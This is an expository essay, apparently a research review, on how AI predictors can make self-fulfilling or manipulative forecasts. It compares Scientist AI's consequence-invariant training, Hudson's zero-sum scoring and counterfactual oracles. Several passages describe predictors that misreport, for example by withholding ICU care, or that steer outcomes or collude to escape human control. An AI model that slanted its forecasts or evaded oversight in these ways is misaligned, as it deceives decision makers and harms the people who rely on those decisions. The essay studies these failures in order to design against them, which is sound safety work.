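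The dataset contains none of this predictor's own published predictions, so the predictor has to learn how people react from other cases. Bengio and colleagues assume that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. If so, the way backers responded to analysts' forecasts is evidence of how they will respond to the predictor's. Developers can also set up small artificial cases in which a prediction affects what it predicts, and add the results to the data. Past reactions could be a poor guide if people trust the AI far more than they ever trusted an analyst. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to "what if you were to output q?" is an open problem.

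During training, the predictor may work through chains of events that include its own released answers, but the design blocks any learning signal from passing back through those answers into the predictor. Developers can block the signal with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating how to adjust a network's weights. The predictor then learns like the outcome-matching learner in the project example, not the score-seeking one.

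Training must not reward a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real or simulated. Bengio warned that a predictor cut off from the world might still model how biased answers would reduce its future errors, for instance by persuading engineers to give it more computing power.

### Leaving the choice to the scaffold

For the project that needs backers, the predictor now answers a different question for each number q that the system might release. If it has learned the backers' reactions correctly, its answer is

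Q(failure | do(release = q)) = 0.2 + 0.4q.

The predictor reports 0.2 if the released number is 0, and 0.4 if it is 0.5. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, then looks for a number that the predictor would still report once that number is released. It solves q = 0.2 + 0.4q, which gives q = 1/3.

These answers give the scaffold all the information a manipulator would need. The scaffold's code determines whether it uses that information, and people can read that code.

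The same calculation handles uncertainty about the backers. Suppose that, given the data, the predictor assigns a 75 per cent probability to a reaction of 0.4q and 25 per cent to a reaction of 0.2q. Its answer is then 0.2 + 0.35q, and the scaffold releases a forecast of about 0.308. If the stronger reaction is correct, the chance of failure after the release is about 0.323. The forecast is slightly too low, but nobody chose the error for its effect.

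If several answers are self-consistent, the scaffold picks one by an explicit, audited rule. If there are none, Bengio and colleagues allow it to release the number that comes closest to being self-consistent. The regulator described earlier stops every project with a published failure probability of 0.3 or more. The gap between the published number and the real chance of failure is smallest just below that cut-off, where the real chance is almost 0.32. A scaffold that minimised the gap would publish a number just under 0.3, and the project would go ahead. The predictor has no preference about the outcome, but a seemingly harmless rule in the scaffold would have decided it.

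The scaffold also contains a guardrail that can withhold an answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It then compares the two in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. The method assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That would be false of a storm warning, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

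Putting the goals in the scaffold makes them visible, but they may still be bad goals, and the predictor's own numbers may still be slanted. The safety case therefore rests on what training can and cannot teach the predictor.

### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which Bengio and colleagues first state informally. The training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing which version to keep must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of its released answers. This applies to actual, predicted and desired consequences.

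The requirement rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and the much more common practice of releasing several versions of a predictor and keeping the one with the best record. Developers must choose between versions using only the fixed dataset. They can include later results in a larger dataset for a new training run, but this raises problems of its own.

The predictor can still be trained to forecast consequences. Training can penalize it for misjudging how dangerous a plan is, but not because a dangerous plan went ahead.

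This rule applies to the training code. Bengio and colleagues use symmetry to define what having no preference would mean for the predictor itself. Suppose a fair coin will decide next year whether Northtown or Southtown gets a new hospital. Each possible future in which the coin lands heads has a twin in which it lands tails and the hospital, with everything that follows from it, is in the other town. The two futures share the same past and are equally likely. A predictor with no preference should give both towns the same probability of getting the hospital, since nothing in the evidence would justify favouring one.

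In general, let σ be a reversible relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past as it was and preserves the prior probability of every event. For any statement x, let σx be the statement that is true in exactly the relabelled versions of the worlds where x is true. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question it can answer,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Some relabellings of this kind always exist, because the framework treats future chance events as fair random bits, and swapping 0 and 1 in any of those bits doesn't change any probabilities. Another relabelling swaps self-fulfilling answers that are equally likely under the prior.

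The posterior passes this test, and the proof takes only a few lines. By the definition of conditional probability,

P_D(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).

The dataset belongs to the past, which σ leaves alone, so D can be replaced by σD:

= P₀(σy and σx and σD) / P₀(σx and σD).

Both the top and the bottom are now prior probabilities of relabelled events, and σ preserves those:

= P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = P_D(y | x).

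So the target of training has no preference between futures that the prior and the data cannot tell apart.

A predictor can pass the test and still be untrustworthy. One that answers 0 to every question is invariant, because relabelling a question never changes its answer. If the scaffold queried it about the project, 0 would be self-consistent and the scaffold would publish it, the same result a steering predictor would have produced. The design therefore has to target the posterior as well as enforce the symmetry.

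A half-trained network, however, will almost always fail the test because its errors will be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the formal requirement to the training process instead of to every predictor it passes through. The objective must give a predictor and its relabelled twin the same score, and each update to one must be as likely as the matching update to the other. An objective that rewarded predictors for getting the hospital built in Northtown would fail this requirement, because it would score a predictor that favours Northtown above its equally accurate twin that favours Southtown.

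They show that the formal condition excludes clear cases like this one, but leave its exact relation to the informal ban for future work. The condition is also hard to check from a predictor's answers alone. It barely applies to the project and its backers, because failure and success are not equally likely and swapping them would change the odds. That case has to rely mostly on the posterior target and the informal ban.

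### A random walk that a predictor could push

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a marker that moves one step left or right along the whole numbers at each tick. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor publishes for it, except that the chance can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Any forecast between those limits is therefore self-fulfilling, so every step has a whole range of self-fulfilling forecasts, whereas Heitzig's start-up had three.

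A predictor that preferred position 10 could exploit this by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. The marker would move right by half a step per tick on average, get from 0 to 10 in about 20 ticks, and then stay close to 10. Steps to the right would still happen as often as predicted, so a check on the predictor's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

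Symmetry does reveal the push. Take the mirror image of the whole process by flipping every random bit that decides a step, and replacing every published probability p with 1 − p. Steps to the right become steps to the left, and position z becomes −z. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior treats all possible published answers as equally likely, so the mirror image preserves the prior and counts as a relabelling. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

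Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

Let b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2 be the push to the right at position z. The condition becomes b(−z) = −b(z), so the pushes at z and −z are equal in size and opposite in direction. In particular, b(0) = 0.

| Position | Push needed to reach 10 | Push that invariance requires, if the push at 5 is +1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 | +1/4 | 0 |
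| 5 | +1/4 | +1/4 |

No invariant predictor can steer the marker to 10 from both sides of 0. If it pushes the marker right at 5, it has to push it left at −5, away from 10, and it can't push at all at 0.

The paper states two limits of the example. The condition does not stop a predictor from steering towards a target that the mirror leaves in place. A predictor that always pushes towards 0 satisfies the condition, because its pushes on the two sides are equal and opposite. A predictor that always pushes away from 0 satisfies it for the same reason, so an invariant predictor could bring about a dangerous outcome if that outcome were "far from the centre, on either side".

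The protection also depends on how many equally likely counterparts an outcome has, and on whether the predictor's question language can describe them. With a single mirror image, the only guarantee is that the predictor can't favour 10 over −10. Bengio and colleagues get a stronger result by bending the line into a ring and adding a random shift to the marker's position after release. Every position then has a counterpart at every other position, so an invariant predictor can't drive the marker towards any of them. They do not analyse how many such symmetries realistic questions have. This seems to me the weakest point of the formal argument, because the outcomes people fear most may have few counterparts. Swapping the names of two similar companies might leave the odds unchanged, but swapping "people keep control of AI" with "people lose control of AI" probably would not.

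The result depends on the prior too. If the prior had assigned probability 1 to the predictor publishing the forecasts that lead to 10, the mirror image would no longer preserve the prior, and the posterior, which is always invariant, would make those same forecasts. This resembles Bunthut's example of a predictor convinced that the box on the desk gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. Treating a release as an intervention removes part of the problem, because the predictor no longer has to guess the answer it is being asked about. But a forecast may also depend on answers the system releases later, and the predictor's beliefs about those still come from the prior. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies can avoid depending on the prior. They therefore ask for a broad, neutral prior and for data that nobody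 has selected to steer the result.

### What the safety case leaves out

Consequence-invariant training removes the direct reward for steering, but a network with a hidden goal could still arise by accident. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) bounds the probability of this under further assumptions. It describes the whole argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

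The case covers hidden goals in a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude cases where people use an honest predictor to do harm, and isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also exclude agentic scaffolds, such as code that carries out whichever plan the predictor rates most profitable. Such scaffolds are a likely use of the technology, and LawZero is itself working on agentic extensions.

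The paper also excludes interacting predictors, so it leaves open whether the safety properties hold when one predictor's answers affect what another has to forecast. It excludes questions written to trick the predictor, and priors or datasets engineered to push its answers in a chosen direction. The theory doesn't specify which harms the guardrail should look for, so the designers of each system must decide that.

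Nobody has yet built the full design. The paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it reports no experiments on a trained Scientist AI. It does propose testing whether a predictor gives different answers to "X is true" and "someone said X" when it should, and whether its answers stay the same when researchers paraphrase or translate a question.

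In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to help train and evaluate core components of the system at scale. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. The short-term plan in the 2025 proposal was to make guardrails by fine-tuning existing language models. If the first products follow that plan, they will start from networks that have already learned to imitate people, so good results from them would be only indirect evidence about a predictor trained from scratch.

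## The case for rewarding predictors so that steering does not pay

The Scientist AI design relies on training that never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Rubi Hudson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, would rather not depend on that. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways a predictor could end up steering even if its developers never deliberately trained it on those effects. It might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Selection among versions, or competition between companies, might favour predictors that steer. A predictor trained only on historical data might behave differently once its answers matter. Finally, developers might build powerful systems by some method other than gradient descent, the usual step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights.

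Hudson has also argued that any process that selects well-behaved systems will select agents that imitate good behaviour too. On this view, developers should assume that the predictor will try to maximise its score, and then choose a scoring rule that it can maximise only by being honest.

### What an ordinary score pays for

In the project example, the quadratic rule gives the false forecast of 0 a better score than the correct forecast of 1/3. Splitting the penalty into its terms for error and uncertainty shows why.

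| Published probability of failure | Real chance | Penalty for error | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The predictor loses 0.040 points by publishing 0, because the forecast is wrong, but gains 0.062 because the project becomes easier to predict. Switching to the logarithmic score helps only partly. It gives a forecast of 0 an infinite penalty if the project fails, so the best-scoring forecast rises to about 0.18, but the real chance of failure is then about 0.27.

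An answer is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score, counting its own effect on the event. It is performatively stable if it still has the best expected score in the world it has produced, which makes it a fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that an optimal answer is almost never stable, whichever proper scoring rule developers use.

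The reason is easiest to see with two outcomes. Every proper rule corresponds to a convex function G, a curve that bends upwards, where G(p) is the expected score of a forecaster who states p and is right. A convex curve is highest at one of its ends, so a forecaster who can move the event has something to gain by moving it towards an extreme. If the real chance is f(p), the expected score is

G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p),

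and the slope of that score is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

The term containing f(p) − p pulls the answer towards accuracy and is zero at a fixed point. The term containing f′(p) rewards the predictor for changing the event's probability, and it usually isn't zero there. An honest answer can be the best one only if small changes to it wouldn't affect that probability, or if G is flat at that point. For the quadratic rule, G is flat only at 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad and smooth family, there is zero probability that the best-scoring answer is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

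Setting the slope to zero also gives the size of the error:

|p − f(p)| = |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

For the quadratic rule this equals the slope of the reaction function times the distance of p from 1/2, so the error cannot exceed half the slope. The backers' reaction has a slope of 0.4, which allows an error of up to 20 percentage points. A forecast of 0 with a real chance of 0.2 reaches that limit. A companion bound limits the forecast's distance from the fixed point to 1/3, and the forecast of 0 reaches that limit too. The project is therefore a worst case among projects with equally responsive backers, and the others would give a predictor less incentive to steer.

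Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic score and 1,000 randomly generated linear reactions. They dropped 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the same as shifting 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the runs had distances above 0.138. The strength of the predictor's influence explained only part of the variation, and the location of the fixed point mattered more. The reactions are simplified, but the results suggest that errors large enough to mislead a gatekeeper would be common, and not only in contrived cases.

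### Can a better scoring rule repair this?

With two outcomes, a scoring rule can keep the error small. By the error formula, this happens when G′/G″ is small everywhere, as it is when G′ is a steep exponential. If G′(p) = e^(40p), the error for the project is at most 0.4/40, or one percentage point. The best answer is then 0.35, and the real chance of failure is 0.34.

The drawback of this rule is that the penalty for a misstatement varies enormously with the true probability. A small misstatement lowers the predictor's score almost 800 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Training a network on such a score would improve its forecasts almost entirely in one part of the range, and it might forecast badly elsewhere. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with an equally strong guarantee has uneven penalties, and that the unevenness grows exponentially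 as developers demand more accuracy.

The repaired rule can still reward a predictor for choosing between futures. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p of a bank run, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-fulfilling. An exponential rule with stakes that rise with p gives its best score near 0.9, where the run probably happens. A mirror-image rule favours 0.1. Whoever chooses the rule therefore also chooses whether a run is likely, perhaps without noticing.

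Even this repair is impossible when there are three or more outcomes. For any proper scoring rule, some reactions to the forecast make the best-scoring forecast inaccurate. When the forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence. A gatekeeper that needs to know whether a system will work, fail harmlessly or do serious harm must consider three outcomes.

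Oesterheld and colleagues find it more promising to train a predictor only to match outcomes, for instance by blocking the gradient through the forecast's effects. But this does not protect against a predictor that already searches for ways to raise its score.

### Asking about each option separately

If a forecast influences the world only through what the decision maker does next, the decision maker can ask about each possible action separately. A forecast of what would happen "if the regulator approves" cannot change whether the regulator approves in that scenario, because the question assumes approval. But the regulator then uses the answers to decide, so they can still influence the actual decision.

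Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that assigns extra care to patients with a predicted chance of death above 70 per cent. Patients of a certain type die 90 per cent of the time without extra care and 20 per cent with it. A score-seeking predictor asked for a single number would publish exactly 70 per cent. These patients would then miss the cut-off, and 90 per cent of them would die. Any other forecast would be further from the death rate that followed it.

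Suppose the unit instead asks for two forecasts of the chance of death, one with extra care and one without, and chooses the option with fewer expected deaths. An honest predictor answers 20 per cent with the care and 90 per cent without it. The unit gives the care, and the quadratic penalty averages 0.16. If the predictor answers 95 per cent with the care and 90 per cent without it, the unit withholds the care and the penalty averages 0.09, because the outcome is less uncertain at a 90 per cent chance of death than at 20 per cent. The false forecast of 95 per cent is never penalised, since no patient receives the care that would expose it. Steering happened to keep more projects alive in the project example, but here the same incentive leads to the deaths of most of the patients.

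Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can make a single predictor honest about the best option if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, regardless of which are good.

Misreporting doesn't always favour the predictable option. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a decision market, in which experts forecast the result of each option and earn a reward for improving on the previous forecast. In one example, the market gives solar energy a 2/3 chance of profit and wind energy 2/5. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing, because only the solar forecast has improved. If the expert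 reports 1/3 for solar but falsely says that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar and the expert can expect a reward of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

A learning system that could score higher by misreporting doesn't always learn to do so. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated a single agent learning from its score while the decision maker always took the option that looked best. Depending on its initial settings, the agent learned either to report honestly or to understate some forecasts. The two kinds of agent differed in only two of their learned weights. So a developer who trains one predictor under such a score and finds it honest has learned little about whether the next one will be honest.

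### Honesty by lottery

Chen and colleagues show how to restore honesty with a single predictor. The decision maker has to choose at random, giving every option at least some chance, and divide the predictor's score by the probability of the option that came up. If option a has probability φₐ and its forecast earns an expected score of sₐ, the overall expected score is

Σ φₐ × (sₐ / φₐ) = Σ sₐ.

The predictor can still change which option is likely to come up, but this no longer changes its expected score, because the probabilities cancel. Each forecast counts as if someone were certain to test it. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that none of them is zero.

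In the intensive care unit, this means withholding extra care from some patients who need it. If the unit withholds it from one in a hundred, about seven more patients in every thousand die. A gatekeeper for dangerous AI systems would have to approve some systems that it believes will do serious harm. Most people would refuse when the time came, and a predictor that foresaw the refusal would again have an incentive to misreport.

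Making the lottery rarer reduces the harm but creates other problems. Dividing a score by a probability of one in ten thousand makes it ten thousand times as large, so the rewards vary widely. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities also expose the decision maker to large worst-case losses. And training can only respond to options that somebody has tried. If a gatekeeper has a one in ten thousand chance of approving each system it would otherwise reject, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it will approve none of the first thousand. During that period, training would not reward the predictor for honesty about rejected systems.

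### Paying for advice instead of forecasts

A decision maker can avoid the lottery by asking for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues prove that a company can pay a single expert in a way that leads them to recommend the option it prefers, for a broad class of preferences, including maximising expected profit. In the simplest case, the expert gets a share of the profit. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later studied decision scoring rules, which reward an expert for both the recommendation and an estimate of how well it will turn out. These rules can elicit the best option and its expected value, but little other information.

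Rewarding a predictor in proportion to how well things go gives up much of the reason for wanting a predictor. The system then has a stake in the outcome, and its safety depends on whether the reward captures what people want. Hudson objects that people often can't specify their values well enough for this. Outcomes can also change those values, or the decision maker's ability to report them honestly. For example, a predictor rewarded according to how satisfied a person later says they are could gain a higher reward from an outcome in which somebody bribes or threatens that person into saying they are satisfied.

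### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and make their scores sum to zero. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. In general, if s is an ordinary symmetric and strictly proper score, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the chosen action and q is the truth about that action, then predictor i receives

s(pᵢ, q) − the average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors.

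The effect is easiest to see in the project example. Suppose that a designated predictor publishes a forecast p, and a rival sees it before submitting a sealed forecast r, which the backers never learn. Developers grade both against the same event, which has a real chance of f(p). The uncertainty term, f(p)(1 − f(p)), is the same for both predictors and cancels, which leaves the publisher with a net expected penalty of

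(p − f(p))² − (r − f(p))².

The rival does best by setting r = f(p). The publisher's net penalty is then (p − f(p))², which is zero only at 1/3. Publishing 0 would still make the project easier to predict, but it would help the rival equally, and the rival would answer 0.2 and beat the publisher by 0.04.

Hudson has proved the general version of this result. If at least one fixed point exists and one predictor always publishes first, all the predictors give the same fixed point in equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own answers. None prefers one fixed point to another. The predictors therefore have no incentive to favour extreme forecasts, but they also have no incentive to choose the fixed point that leads to the better future. For Heitzig's start-up, a 10 per cent chance of success would be as good an answer as 90 per cent.

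With conditional forecasts, the decision maker's preferences determine which option is chosen. Hudson's main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities for every option, and that the decision maker takes the most favourable forecast for each option and then picks the option that looks best. Under these assumptions, honest reporting by all predictors is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision maker picks the option they would pick if they knew the true probabilities, and all predictors report honestly on that option.

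Suppose both predictors tell the intensive care unit that 95 per cent of patients will die with extra care and 90 per cent without. The unit withholds the care and both predictors score zero. If one of them changes its forecast for extra care to the true 20 per cent, the unit believes it and gives the care. The other predictor's forecast is now wrong by 75 percentage points, and the honest one wins by 0.75², or about 0.56. The predictors therefore can't sustain the shared lie. A predictor also can't gain by making the worse option look better. If it says that only 5 per cent of patients will die without extra care, the unit withholds the care, and a rival that said 90 per cent wins by about 0.72.

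The scheme depends on believing the more favourable forecast, since otherwise a single pessimistic forecast could keep a good option from ever being tried. This rule is uncomfortable for a gatekeeper, because if two predictors disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous, the gatekeeper has to believe the one that calls it safe. In equilibrium the predictors agree about the chosen option, but a gatekeeper exists partly for cases where something has gone wrong. Hudson acknowledges that decision makers may find it hard to ignore half of what they hear. With two predictors, averaging the forecasts also works for anyone who maximises expected value. With three or more, one honest predictor may be unable to shift the average far enough, although *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, shows that averaging still works if predictors can change their answers in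 groups.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can give this guarantee for every set of preferences the decision maker might have, so the right incentives are unlikely to appear by accident.

### Forecasts for the options nobody takes

The theorem guarantees much less about rejected options. Predictors have no incentive to misreport these options, but often little incentive to forecast them accurately. In the intensive care unit, both predictors could forecast that 25 per cent of patients would die without extra care, when in fact 90 per cent would. A rival could expose the error only by getting the unit to withhold care, which would require forecasting a death rate below 20 per cent, even further from the truth. The false forecast can therefore persist indefinitely.

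Predictors have much less room to misstate the results of close alternatives. Suppose another treatment has a true death rate of 21 per cent. If one predictor says 40 per cent, a rival can say 19.9 per cent, get the treatment chosen and win easily. Only forecasts within about a percentage point of the truth are safe from this.

This weakness is tolerable if the decision maker only needs to find the best option, but serious if the forecasts also train another AI system, because a mediocre plan and a disastrous one could get much the same rating. Hudson recognises the problem and suggests some randomisation, limited to options the decision maker would be willing to take. Under mild conditions, predictors then have to be honest about every option that has a positive probability of being chosen, and the decision maker never has to risk a catastrophe. A more aggressive rule picks an option on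 which the predictors disagree whenever there is one. This makes honesty strictly best for every option, but it depends on perfect knowledge. With the slightest noise in the forecasts, the predictors would disagree about everything, and the rule could select any option.

The options also have to be detailed, because the predictor can influence whatever they leave open. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the predictor can still influence what they order there. Similarly, "approve the system" covers many ways of building and monitoring it. Hudson shows that a decision maker can search a long list of detailed options by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking for forecasts about each half, so a million options need about 20 comparisons. An even quicker method is to ask a predictor outside the competition which option the process will end up choosing, then compare that option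 with all the rest together.

### What happened when Hudson trained the predictors

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision maker with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those with better forecasts. During training, Hudson deliberately gave the predictors credit for how their forecasts changed the choice.

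With an ordinary score, the predictors became the most accurate of all on the action the decision maker chose, because they steered the decision maker towards actions that were easy to predict. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker's results kept improving. The differences were statistically significant and persisted when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the decision rule or the number of predictors, or first trained the predictors on historical data.

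In one of the two zero-sum versions, the predictor competed against a frozen copy that gave identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy reduced the steering about as much as removing the credit for influencing the choice. This is expected, because the gradient through the choice of action is multiplied by the gap between the two predictors' scores, which is zero when their forecasts are identical. The dropout version reduced steering faster and further. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help, because the more accurate predictor then gains when the decision maker picks the action on which the two forecasts differ.

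The experiments show that zero-sum scoring can cancel a strong incentive to steer in a simple setting. They provide less evidence about the predictors that motivate the proposal, which would search for high-scoring answers on their own initiative. For an ordinary network trained by gradient descent, blocking the gradient is simpler and gives much the same protection against identical copies. Hudson doubts that larger experiments of this kind would reveal much about goal-directed systems, and puts more weight on the theory.

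### Predictors that know different things

The theory's weakest assumption is that the predictors share the same knowledge. Suppose two predictors forecast how much a user will enjoy various films, and one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other then gains whenever the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, so it has a reason to recommend the film dishonestly. In general, a predictor with better information about some options benefits from steering decisions towards them.

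Hudson hopes that predictors trained together will stay about equally good, so that none can easily tell where it has an advantage. Hudson searched for a long time for a rule that works when predictors have private information, and now doubts that one exists. Which option is chosen reveals something about the other predictors' forecasts, so each predictor has an incentive to report how an option would turn out given that it was chosen, rather than just how it would turn out.

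Using copies of a single model solves the information problem, but each copy has to treat the other's answers as fixed. If a predictor instead assumes that its copy will answer exactly as it does, its expected net score is zero whatever it answers, so it has no incentive to be accurate. Hudson's result therefore requires predictors that consider only what their own answers cause, and Hudson regards guaranteeing this as an open problem.

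Oesterheld has suggested a simpler arrangement that doesn't need shared knowledge. One predictor recommends an action and is rewarded in proportion to how well it turns out, while another forecasts the results of that action and gets an ordinary proper score. Hudson replied that this again trains a system to maximise somebody's idea of a good outcome, whereas the zero-sum method leaves people to compare the forecasts and choose. Oesterheld answered that judging one actual outcome is much easier than judging an enormous list of possible ones, and that predictors may learn to make such lists look attractive. Choosing between forecasts is easy under Hudson's method when the question is narrow, such as whether a patient will survive, but Oesterheld's worry seems more pressing when the forecasts describe the consequences of building a powerful AI system.

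### Collusion, later rounds and pretraining

Two predictors that care only about their zero-sum scores have nothing to gain by colluding, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. They could still cooperate if they both cared about something else, such as escaping human control. Hudson replies that such a plan requires long-term goals, which zero-sum training makes predictors less likely to develop. An agreement to give bad forecasts would also be unstable during training, because gradient descent would keep rewarding whichever predictor broke it. These are reasons to think collusion is less likely to begin, but they offer no protection once two predictors share a goal from some other source.

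A predictor facing an ordinary score might accept a lower score now to make questions in later rounds easier. With equally informed rivals and a zero-sum score, its expected score is zero in every future, so it gains nothing by making the world easier or harder to predict. But it also has no incentive to leave the future alone, and may change it as a side effect. Repeated forecasting also brings back the problem of unequal knowledge. Chen and colleagues note that even in a well-designed prediction market, a trader may profit by misleading the others and correcting their mistakes later.

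A zero-sum score is harder to use in pretraining, where a large model does most of its learning. The model learns from a fixed body of text or records that its forecasts cannot affect, so there is no steering for the score to discourage. Hudson has said it is unclear how training on such data could instil incentives that carry over to situations where forecasts do matter. One option is to train out any steering afterwards, which is partly why Hudson ran the second experiment. This would be risky with a predictor that already plans beyond the current question. Another option is to mix simulated decisions into pretraining, with simple AI decision makers standing in for the people who act on the forecasts. Hudson suspects that older models could generate many such examples. The predictor might then learn to be honest only in situations that resemble the simulations. Hudson considers that an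 unnatural lesson for it to learn, but has not tested this with a large model.

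## The case for removing the influence or the choice of answer

Hudson's zero-sum scores need at least two predictors, but two other proposals need only one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, would grade the predictor only on answers that nobody reads, since those cannot change the events they describe. Heitzig would let answers change events but remove the predictor's choice of answer.

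### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an AI system that can only answer questions an oracle. They designed the counterfactual oracle to be safe even under the pessimistic assumptions that it is extremely intelligent, that it seeks as much reward as possible, and that at least one possible answer would trick people into releasing it.

For each question, the oracle submits an answer, and with some small probability the system permanently hides it from people. An automatic scorer stores the hidden answer, waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

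In the project example, the chance of failure is 0.2 if nobody reads a forecast. If ε is the probability of erasure, the oracle's expected quadratic penalty for answering p is

ε × [(p − 0.2)² + 0.16].

This is smallest at p = 0.2, whatever the value of ε. An ordinary quadratic score favoured the false answer 0, because publishing 0 kept the backers' support. Here the backers never see a graded answer, so the oracle cannot gain by influencing them. The argument assumes a predictor that searches for the highest score, the kind Hudson worries about.

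The erasures have to be random. A participant in the online discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* points out that if the oracle can't tell which answers the system will erase, the graded questions are a fair sample of all the questions people ask. An oracle that does well on them should do equally well on the rest, at least at the task it is scored on.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. Company 20, for example, earned 6 if nobody saw its forecast, but 7.8 after a public forecast of 6.

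The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones. A fully trained network predicts what each company would earn if the forecast were erased, but profit is 30 per cent higher when the forecast is public. If every company comes up equally often, the average squared error on public forecasts is about 19. For the company in the example, the public forecast that would have come true is 10.5, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

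### Erasure that happens only in the model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moves the erasures from the real world into the model the oracle uses for planning. The oracle first learns a model of the world as it is, in which people read its answers. It then plans in an altered copy of that model, where the screen stays blank whatever the oracle writes. It finds the answer that would score best in the altered copy and displays it in the real world, so nobody has to go without an answer.

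The drawback is that the oracle never observes a blank screen, so its records contain no direct example of what it has to predict. Holtman interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as exploration, in which a learning system occasionally does something unusual to see what happens. As a substitute for erasures, Holtman suggests using earlier occasions when people received an answer to a different question, which told them as little about the present one as a blank screen would. For the project, these would be records of how backers behaved when the only published forecasts concerned other projects.

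### The answer is out of date once people read it

Both versions put the project's chance of failure at 0.2, but the chance is 0.28 once the backers have read that answer. Across 300 such projects, people would expect 60 failures and see 84. Heitzig objects that the answer assumes nobody learns it, which is false as soon as somebody reads it, and that whoever asked the question already knew this when they asked.

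For some questions the error doesn't matter. A forecast of a comet's path has no such error, because people's reactions can't change the path. Even for the project, an investor who would accept any failure chance below 0.5 makes the same decision at 0.2 as at 0.28, though an investor with a limit of 0.25 does not. In other cases people need to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks usually want self-defeating predictions. A developer who asks how likely a new AI system is to do harm may want to know the risk if nobody acts on the answer, and will be glad if repairs then make the estimate too high.

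One participant in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* hopes that the errors will generally be small, because the oracle does not search for self-confirming answers. Merton's example of a bank run gives reason to doubt this, since a forecast that a run is fairly likely could start one even if the predictor did not choose that forecast for that purpose.

### What erasure costs a gatekeeper

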